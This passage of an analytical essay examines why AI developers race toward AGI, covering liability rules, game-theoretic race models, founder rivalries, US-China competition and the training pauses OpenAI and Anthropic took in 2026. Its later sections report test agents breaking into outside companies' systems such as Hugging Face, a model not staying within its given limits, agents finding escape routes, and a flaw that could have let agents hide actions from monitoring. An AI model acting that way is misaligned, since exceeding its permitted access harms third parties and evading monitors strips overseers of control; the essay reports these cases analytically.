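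If only the leader is liable, the liability doesn't cancel out. The leader then deploys if πV > I + (1 − π)L, where L is what it would owe after a catastrophe.

| Leader's liability (L) | Value of AGI at which it deploys |
|---|---|
| None | $0.56 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion | $0.61 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| $200 trillion | $22.8 trillion |

Any liability delays deployment somewhat. But to make the leader wait until deployment would benefit the two competitors combined, the liability (L) has to equal 2D, or $200 trillion, because each competitor would lose D in a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concedes that nobody could put up that much money. The largest liability a real company might be able to pay, $0.5 trillion, hardly changes when the leader deploys. Promising the follower about 49% of the prize would delay deployment as much as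 the $200 trillion liability, because the leader would gain little by going first.

D cancels out only if, when one competitor waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for another year, D would affect the decision again. The paper cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which competitors choose before a race has begun, and restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. So the result applies to the last stage of a race that nobody expects to stop, not to every decision developers make now.

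It also requires both competitors to be equally safe. Suppose one believes that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 89%. By its estimate, going first would then reduce its expected loss from a $100 trillion catastrophe by $1 trillion, twice the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing. A worse catastrophe would give it more reason to hurry, and a small amount of motivated reasoning about its own carefulness would be enough to create this incentive.

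The competitors in the model are states, mainly the United States and China, and no court could impose the same liability on both, though companies in one country are easier to hold liable. The paper proposes that a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. The formula is less strict, because it includes the loss only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, a certain loss of $0.5 trillion would raise the deployment threshold to $1.11 trillion, compared with $0.61 trillion for a loss that depends on catastrophe. A penalty for skipping the certificate therefore deters more than a lawsuit afterwards, and would work much like a licence.

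### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that OpenAI's approach in Illinois was "pretty indefensible". In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he argues that developers should be made to pay for disasters that no court could deal with afterwards, through strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

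Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an uninsurable catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. A court can make the developer pay only if the smaller accident happens, so it would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages for the expected punitive damages to equal $100 million. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this, and could avoid it by making the system safer.

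The proposal works less well for the risks that critics of the race fear most. A 1% chance of $100 trillion of harm is an expected harm of $1 trillion, so if a warning accident had a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $10 trillion. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, and some catastrophes might come without warning. Judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that, under the Constitution, punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the $10 billion example they are a hundred times the compensation.

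To influence what companies build, Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and give developers of more limited systems a safe harbour from it. A company could then avoid the extra cost by making a tool for designing drugs instead of an AGI that might do the same work. Even liability too small to stop a developer could therefore change its direction. But if investors think AGI is worth many times more than specialised tools, a penalty limited by the company's assets may not be enough. Aguirre also wants legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI.

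### Slow courts and foreign rivals

Courts usually act long after the decision they are judging. Adam Raine's parents were still waiting for a ruling on liability fifteen months after they sued OpenAI, and developers can release several new models in that time.

Delay alone weakens the deterrent but doesn't remove it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, damages due in five years still count for 62% of their face value. Uncertainty is probably a bigger problem. An engineer can't easily design a system to meet a standard of care that a judge will define in 2031, and an executive who expects to have sold his shares by then has less reason to try. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers were willing to cover the risk, because they would charge for it immediately.

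American courts also can't enforce liability against a Chinese laboratory that has no customers or assets in the United States. Opponents of liability conclude that it would slow American companies and let China take the lead. This objection is serious if the liability is large enough to stop a company for years, but it is weak for liability that companies could pay, which by the estimate above would delay them by days or weeks.

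## Competition and other explanations for the race

AI companies might race because each expects the others to go ahead. This could happen even if their leaders valued AGI correctly, judged its dangers without bias, owed shareholders nothing and had to pay for any harm they caused. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If both men meant what they said, each is going faster than he would choose to if his competitors slowed down.

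### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this situation mathematically in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. If the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

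A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose n equally matched firms compete, and the first to reach AGI causes doom with probability d. Doom costs every firm C, whoever caused it. If there is no doom, the winner gets a prize V and the others get nothing. The expected payoffs are

If the firm gets there first: (1 − d)V − dC

If a rival gets there first: −dC

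A catastrophe would harm a firm just as much if a rival built AGI as if the firm did. So, as in the earlier example of two competitors deciding when to deploy, the firm would rather build AGI itself, even if it expects to lose either way. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

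How much safety will a firm give up? Suppose d is 10% for a firm that spends everything on safety and rises steadily to 30% for one that spends everything on speed. A firm that becomes 1% faster raises its chance of winning by about (1 − 1/n)%. That is nothing for a firm without rivals, 0.5% for one of two firms and 0.9% for one of ten. In return, it runs a slightly higher risk of doom if it wins, which would cost it both the prize and C. It stops moving money from safety to speed when the gain equals the cost:

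(1 − 1/n)(1 − d)V = (d − 0.1)(V + C)

More rivals make the left side larger, so each firm accepts a higher d. These are the results if V is $1 trillion and C is $4 trillion:

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Probability of doom if AGI arrives | Value of AGI to the winner | Value to each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 18.2% | $91 billion | −$727 billion |
| 3 | 53% | 20.6% | −$29 billion | −$824 billion |
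| 5 | 62% | 22.4% | −$121 billion | −$897 billion |
| 10 | 69% | 23.7% | −$186 billion | −$949 billion |

AGI is worth building when two firms compete but not when three do. The three firms build it anyway because losing to a rival would be much worse.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

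A firm can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. Suppose one of the three firms in the example could bind itself to spend only 30% on speed. The other two would cut their share from 53% to 47%, since they would have a slower competitor to beat and less to fear if it won. The probability of doom would fall from 20.6% to 18.5%. Even the cautious firm's expected loss would fall, from $559 billion to $538 billion. But once its rivals had slowed down, breaking its promise would cut that loss by another $33 billion, so the commitment would work only if the rivals knew the firm couldn't break it.

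The model assumes firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, so optimism may already be built into it. If the prize in the example were $0.1 trillion instead of $1 trillion, three firms would spend only 7% on speed. Without a prize, they wouldn't race at all. The belief that the winner takes nearly everything may also be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic can't both be first, yet both have large revenues. However, AGI might concentrate the market in a way that today's models haven't.

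### How much speed competition adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the effect of competition. He models three laboratories from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get there, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing each uses for research, they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1%.

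Gan separates two reasons for the difference in catastrophe probability. Each laboratory wants to win the commercial prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap if it is done before removing the second cause. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44% respectively.

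These percentages depend on an assumption that favours competition. Gan set the effect of speed on a laboratory's chance of winning so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing to research. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the other laboratories' losses would alone lead a laboratory to pass up a reduction of only 0.0075. Competition explains the rest because the model includes no other possible cause. In reality, exaggerated hopes or an underestimate of the danger might explain some of it.

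The common rule in Gan's model also serves only the laboratories' joint interests, so even laboratories that coordinate ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. His results therefore can't show whether competition matters more than developers' ability to shift harm onto the public.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve alone. In his main calculation, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. He adds that their response depends on the prize, and that they might not slow down at all.

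### When rivals would stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the model in which even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter deployment, assumes that waiting just lets the rival go first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead model two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Going further eventually becomes so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each firm knows the other is rational and can immediately see it stop, both stop by a definite point.

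The outcome changes if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms continue until disaster, although each would prefer that both stop. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or continue until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since a firm that can quickly detect a rival's halt may wait for the rival to stop first.

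Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also study firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace. If the risk of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. So if both firms thought the risk was low when it was high, they would lose a shared reason for restraint.

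Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. The longer a firm can keep a new system hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

### Distrust between the founders

Trust between the heads of the leading companies appears to be low. The technology journalist Kevin Roose describes the rivalry between Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk in his book *The AGI Chronicles*. After reading a review copy, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that each of them believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) says it is too cynical to think they are only after money, since all three already have plenty. He thinks each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won, and fears losing the race even more than the dangers of AI.

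This distrust helped to create the competitors. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, describes how this happened in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a lecture on safety before founding DeepMind. When Musk and Altman first discussed OpenAI, they talked about being safer than DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

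The race might have had one fewer developer if Amodei had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind instead of starting Anthropic. Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese article about Roose's book, reports that in 2020 he privately told colleagues he was worried about OpenAI's leadership. He complained, among other things, that it had misrepresented its negotiations with Microsoft and deceived employees. He considered moving to DeepMind, whose safety research he valued, until his colleague Jared Kaplan suggested starting a company. A new company that is safer than the others can still make the race more dangerous if it leads them to cut back on safety.

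If three founders each believe they run the safest company, at least two are wrong, so a founder's confidence in their own company is poor evidence that the company deserves it. The founders may still have reasoned honestly. People who trusted an existing laboratory had less reason to found another, and founders may also disagree about what a good outcome would be.

Kevin Roose said in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that Amodei's scientific hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard first tried to keep the discovery secret, then urged the American government to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis did. Roose says Amodei sincerely holds a similar view, that it is essential for the "good guys" to build powerful AI first.

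OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a possible test of this kind of motive. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. That promise would be easier to keep for a company that only wanted a safe outcome than for one that wanted power for itself. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, so if its leaders trust none of the others, they can keep racing without breaking the promise.

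Cowen says that any theory of the race has to explain why companies keep increasing their spending on computing while they talk about pausing. His theory does explain it, but so do profit, optimism and competition, so the spending is no reason to prefer his. He isn't alarmed by the rivalry and would like all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect such a close race to be dangerous. Cowen's view is more convincing for harms to customers, who can switch to a safer company, than for a catastrophe, which would harm people whichever company they used.

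### Joining in, curiosity and power

Musk gives a simpler reason. He says AI is coming anyway, and he would rather take part than watch. He may well be right that his absence wouldn't have prevented AGI. But in the example above, a fifth firm makes the others hurry, which raises the probability of doom from 21.7% to 22.4%. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, the newcomer adds almost $700 billion of expected harm.

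In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and also registered xAI. A critic could see this as an attempt to hold rivals back while he caught up, but it is equally consistent with his wanting a pause, not expecting one and preparing to compete.

Scientists may also find the work too exciting to give up. According to Persuasion, Geoffrey Hinton has alluded to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in saying that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist even when its consequences are frightening. This could explain why researchers work on AGI, but they could make the same discoveries more slowly. Curiosity leads to a race mainly when people want to be the first to know, and it doesn't explain the spending on data centres.

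Power is a stronger incentive to win than money. Cowen uses the word neutrally, to mean the ability to achieve one's aims before others can achieve theirs. Someone who wants money might be content with a third of a huge market, but someone who wants to decide how AGI changes the world can't share that decision equally with people he distrusts. Power is therefore part of V, the private prize in the rule for going ahead. Critics who attribute the race to optimism about the prize and those who attribute it to ambition may be describing the same belief, that AGI will give its owner extraordinary influence.

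### Rivalry between states

Many politicians and executives say that the United States has to build AGI before China does. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called winning the race "imperative". *Against racing to AGI* rejects this view and identifies four assumptions behind it: that AGI can be built soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that other countries are racing or soon will be.

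Supporters add that AGI's benefits would come sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and perhaps to help with their research. They also argue that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead would become decisive.

On these assumptions, two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with the payoffs in the two middle columns of the table below. These numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The last two columns subtract an invented penalty for the risk of catastrophe, which is 1.5 for each state if one of them races and 2 if both do.

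| State's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, with catastrophe risk | Rival races, with catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

When the risks of racing are counted, a state does best by doing whatever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar argument. It says that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control over AGI, its misuse by the winner, and a preventive war started by a country that fears domination. It adds that the first country to build AGI might fail to dominate the others. The paper concedes that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that states can influence their opponents through cooperation and deterrence.

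However, with the payoffs in the table, racing is a state's better choice once the chance that its rival will race exceeds 25%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". If he is right, showing that both countries would gain from restraint won't stop them from racing. They would also need ways to check on each other. *Against racing to AGI* is most persuasive as an argument for developing these checks early, since a government that announces a race makes its opponent more likely to join one.

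Rivalry with China may help explain why nobody restrains the American companies, though it doesn't explain why they began trying to build AGI. A rule that applied to all of them could ease the pressure they put on one another, but a government that fears falling behind China has a reason not to impose one. The companies can also use that fear to oppose narrower rules. OpenAI has argued that certain restrictions, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances in the race. That may be true, but the restrictions would also cost OpenAI money.

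### "Someone else will build it"

Competition and the four factors mostly work together. The simplified version of the Chicago model shows how, if one thing changes at a time for its three firms:

| Change | Share spent on speed | Probability of doom if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20.6% |
| One firm leaves | 41% | 18.2% |
| The prize is worth $0.1 trillion | 7% | 11.4% |
| Firms think speed adds half as much risk as it really does | 100% | 30% |
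| Each firm counts $100 trillion of harm, not $4 trillion | 3% | 10.6% |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table can't rank the explanations. It shows that the firms can race without making any mistake, so not all four factors are necessary. But how hard they race depends heavily on what they think they can win, how dangerous they think haste is, and how much of the harm they count. Stronger liability could make them count more of it, and so could directors who gave weight to people outside the company.

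A developer who believes that someone else will build AGI anyway will put a lower value on q, the risk it adds, in the rule for going ahead. In the earlier example, the developer would satisfy the rule if it believed there was more than a 60% chance that a rival would otherwise build the same system, just as soon and just as dangerously, because that would cut the risk it adds from 0.01 to below 0.004.

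The claim that someone will eventually build AGI is easier to defend than the claim that, if one developer stopped, another would build it just as soon and just as dangerously. A developer that acts on the second claim with evidence only for the first is using a sound forecast as an excuse. Even the second claim can be true partly because developers believe it. If three companies each go ahead because they expect the other two to, all three forecasts are correct. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but that doesn't excuse it from seeking an agreement under which all three would stop.

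A developer could test its forecasts about competitors by privately recording, before it releases a model, when it expects each rival to match it, and later comparing those dates with what happened. If it repeatedly expected rivals to catch up sooner than they did, the forecasts might reflect motivated reasoning, since close competition gives it a reason to move quickly. Forecasts from outsiders with the same information would help distinguish bias from ordinary forecasting error.

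How a company behaves when it is ahead is also evidence of why it races. If it hurries only because a rival is close behind, it should use part of a comfortable lead for safety work. If it finds a new reason to keep its pace, the rival probably wasn't the main reason. Another test is whether it supports rules that apply to all competitors, because such rules remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want such rules out of self-interest, so supporting them doesn't prove altruism. Support does fit the claim that competition is the problem, especially if a company supports the rules both when it is behind and when it is ahead, since a leader might just want to freeze its lead.

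The Manhattan Project, Amodei's historical model, shows why one test isn't enough. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to having one. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Their fear of Germany had been real, but the project no longer depended on it, because the war with Japan, curiosity and the effort they had already put in gave them other reasons to continue.

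## What developers' pauses in 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in 2026. Elster suggests judging people's motives by whether they act on them even when it hurts them, and these pauses are the best chance so far to apply that test to whole companies. How much we can infer about the companies' motives depends on how much they lost by pausing and on what else could have led them to pause.

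### A pledge with a new condition

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this promise in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor, Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them.

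So if Anthropic is level with OpenAI, the policy doesn't require it to pause, however dangerous its next model looks. Anthropic made this argument months before that summer's incidents, so although a critic could call it convenient, Anthropic didn't invent it to excuse its response to them.

In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither position required either company to slow down by itself.

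### What stopped, and for how long

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into outside organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also got into four other services that OpenAI didn't name.

At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). It did not commit anyone to slowing down. Critics quickly accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and trying to capture their regulators. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds the complaint that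 the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That complaint is fair to make of Amodei, who runs a company, but most of the signatories don't run one.

The pauses were narrower than the headlines suggested. Most affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The last one affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data.

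| Developer and date | Length | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Some research, under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Several weeks | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests | Other training |
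| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic described its own in a post of 31 August, which Mills and Sabin covered for Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the one that began in November.

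OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. It still intended to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level but that its safeguards were good enough. It released Astra two days later but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

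In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first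 step.

Altman agreed and promised to match that step, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. But ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

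Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If Anthropic removes something, METR can say publicly what kind of information it was and whether it thinks the removal was justified (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

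On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced the six-week delay. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A few hours later Altman and Brockman replied with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI should become.

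### Did the pauses cost anything?

If directors had a strict duty to maximise profit, they wouldn't agree to a pause that cost shareholders money. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave no figure, but the earlier method for pricing a year's delay, with the same 10% return, gives a rough estimate.

| Pause | Company's value | Cost to owners |
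|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 days | $1.25 trillion | $3.6 billion |
| Anthropic, six weeks | $1.5 trillion | $16 billion |

Both figures could be too high, because other work continued and may make up some of the lost time. They could also be too low if customers switch to a rival permanently. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) also reports that Anthropic recently suspended the release of new frontier models to the public. If the report is right, a lasting suspension could cost much more than the training delay, because new models bring in revenue.

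OpenAI may sacrifice more through monitoring than through its pauses. The company estimates that its new system for monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If OpenAI monitored all its computing this way, it would get about 17% less work done on a fixed budget, equivalent to losing two months of every year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, but that loss continues after training resumes.

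So the pauses don't fit a duty that forbids any costly caution. But OpenAI and Anthropic are poor tests of that duty, because OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they make safety decisions, and Anthropic's may weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns. Meta's delay is more relevant because Meta is an ordinary corporation. Even so, a board that cared only about profit might hold back a model that wasn't secure.

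Investors can also press a company without relying on any legal duty, and the timing of pauses is better evidence about this kind of pressure. Anthropic announced its longest pause eleven days after listing, when its share price had recently dipped below the offer price. This is some evidence against the theory that talk of slowing down was marketing for the share offering, because such talk should have faded once Anthropic had investors' money. It isn't decisive, because most of the company's staff can't sell the bulk of their shares until May 2027, so it still has a reputation to protect. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so the same test can't be applied to it.

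### Taking the incidents seriously

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training, put Astra in its most dangerous category for hacking, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is evidence against strong motivated reasoning, which would probably have led the companies to do less and explain the incidents away. OpenAI, for example, could have called the break-in a fault in one test.

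A weaker bias is harder to rule out, and would most likely show in the companies' confidence in their own precautions. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown ways out. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

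OpenAI was therefore too confident in August, but motivated reasoning may not be the cause. Its engineers were protecting a complicated system against agents with new abilities, and could have missed the same flaws even if they had hoped to find them. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on better evidence. In tests modelled on the July incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 56% of the time. However, these were OpenAI's own tests, and a model may behave differently outside them.

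In his new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Motivated reasoning could make this promise empty, because Anthropic would never have to stop if it never changed its mind. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Letting METR publish its own conclusions partly answers this objection. Outsiders with access could embarrass Anthropic if it were more confident than the evidence justified, but they can't make it stop.

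### Harm to outsiders

OpenAI responded substantially to the July attack even though the victims were other companies. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim about shifted liability, which is that developers respond only to losses they have to bear.

But liability law can deal with this kind of harm. Hugging Face was an identifiable company with lawyers, no customer had misused the agents, and OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage. The theory predicts that developers will neglect harms too large to pay for or too scattered to trace, and nothing on that scale happened in 2026.

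The incidents also threatened the developers. An agent that can escape into another company's network might be able to damage its own developer's network too. Anthropic says it used its delay to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. This work protects the public from a stolen model, but it also protects Anthropic's valuable property.

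The six-week delay is harder to explain by fear of damages. Assuming that Anthropic could pay $500 billion in damages, the $16 billion delay would pay for itself through lower liability only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than three percentage points. If Anthropic counted $100 trillion of harm as its own loss, a cut of less than 0.02 points would be enough. The delay could therefore mean that Anthropic cares about harm beyond the damages it could be made to pay, or that it expected the delay to win customers or prevent harsher regulation, gains that the calculation leaves out.

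Amodei's position on the law supports the same conclusion as the delay. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that new regulation shouldn't weaken existing liability and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. This is nearly the opposite of the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. But he wants companies to pay when they have failed to take reasonable care, which would still leave the public with most of the cost of a catastrophe.

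### Fourteen days or sixty

Competition should produce short, partial pauses and calls for everyone to slow down together, which describes 2026 well. OpenAI's two training pauses with a stated length total 25 days, about 7% of the year, and other work continued during both. The calls to slow down together included the employees' letter, Altman's talk of a joint pause and Amodei's two essays.

Amodei's legal proposal is more telling, because it would require a longer wait than his own company observes voluntarily. He recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which Amodei admits is "much shorter", as quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026). His beliefs about the benefits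 and dangers are the same in both cases, yet he prefers a wait at least four times as long if his rivals have to observe it too. Optimism and motivated reasoning can't easily explain that gap, because they would affect both numbers.

The comparison is imperfect because the legal rule may cover fewer models than Anthropic's own, and because recommending a law is much easier than obeying it. Even so, the gap is close to a direct measure of how much rivals change what Amodei is willing to do.

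The 14-day wait also delays research only slightly. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, Anthropic would lose only about 2.3 days of work, because it can keep using the old model while it waits. A 60-day wait would lose 10 days.

Amodei also gives reasons to continue that don't depend on competition. In January he agreed with Hassabis that a pause by everyone would be better for the world. But in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first depends on rivals, so the other two would still be reasons to continue if all rivals agreed to stop. By his own account, competition is part of why Anthropic doesn't go more slowly, but its unwillingness to stop also comes from optimism.

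OpenAI also blames the lack of shared rules. According to Diario TI, it argues that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. This fits the models in which distrust keeps firms racing. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. A developer that keeps racing mainly out of distrust should care a great deal about both. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed evaluators to be able to block training or release, which would address the distrust more directly. This would also bind Anthropic, so his support is somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

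### Other reasons to stop

Government pressure is one of several ordinary explanations that could account for much of the same behaviour. In June and July the Trump administration was already restricting new models. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects the government to hold up its next model loses less by delaying it voluntarily. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra, but OpenAI may have expected to be told to do so.

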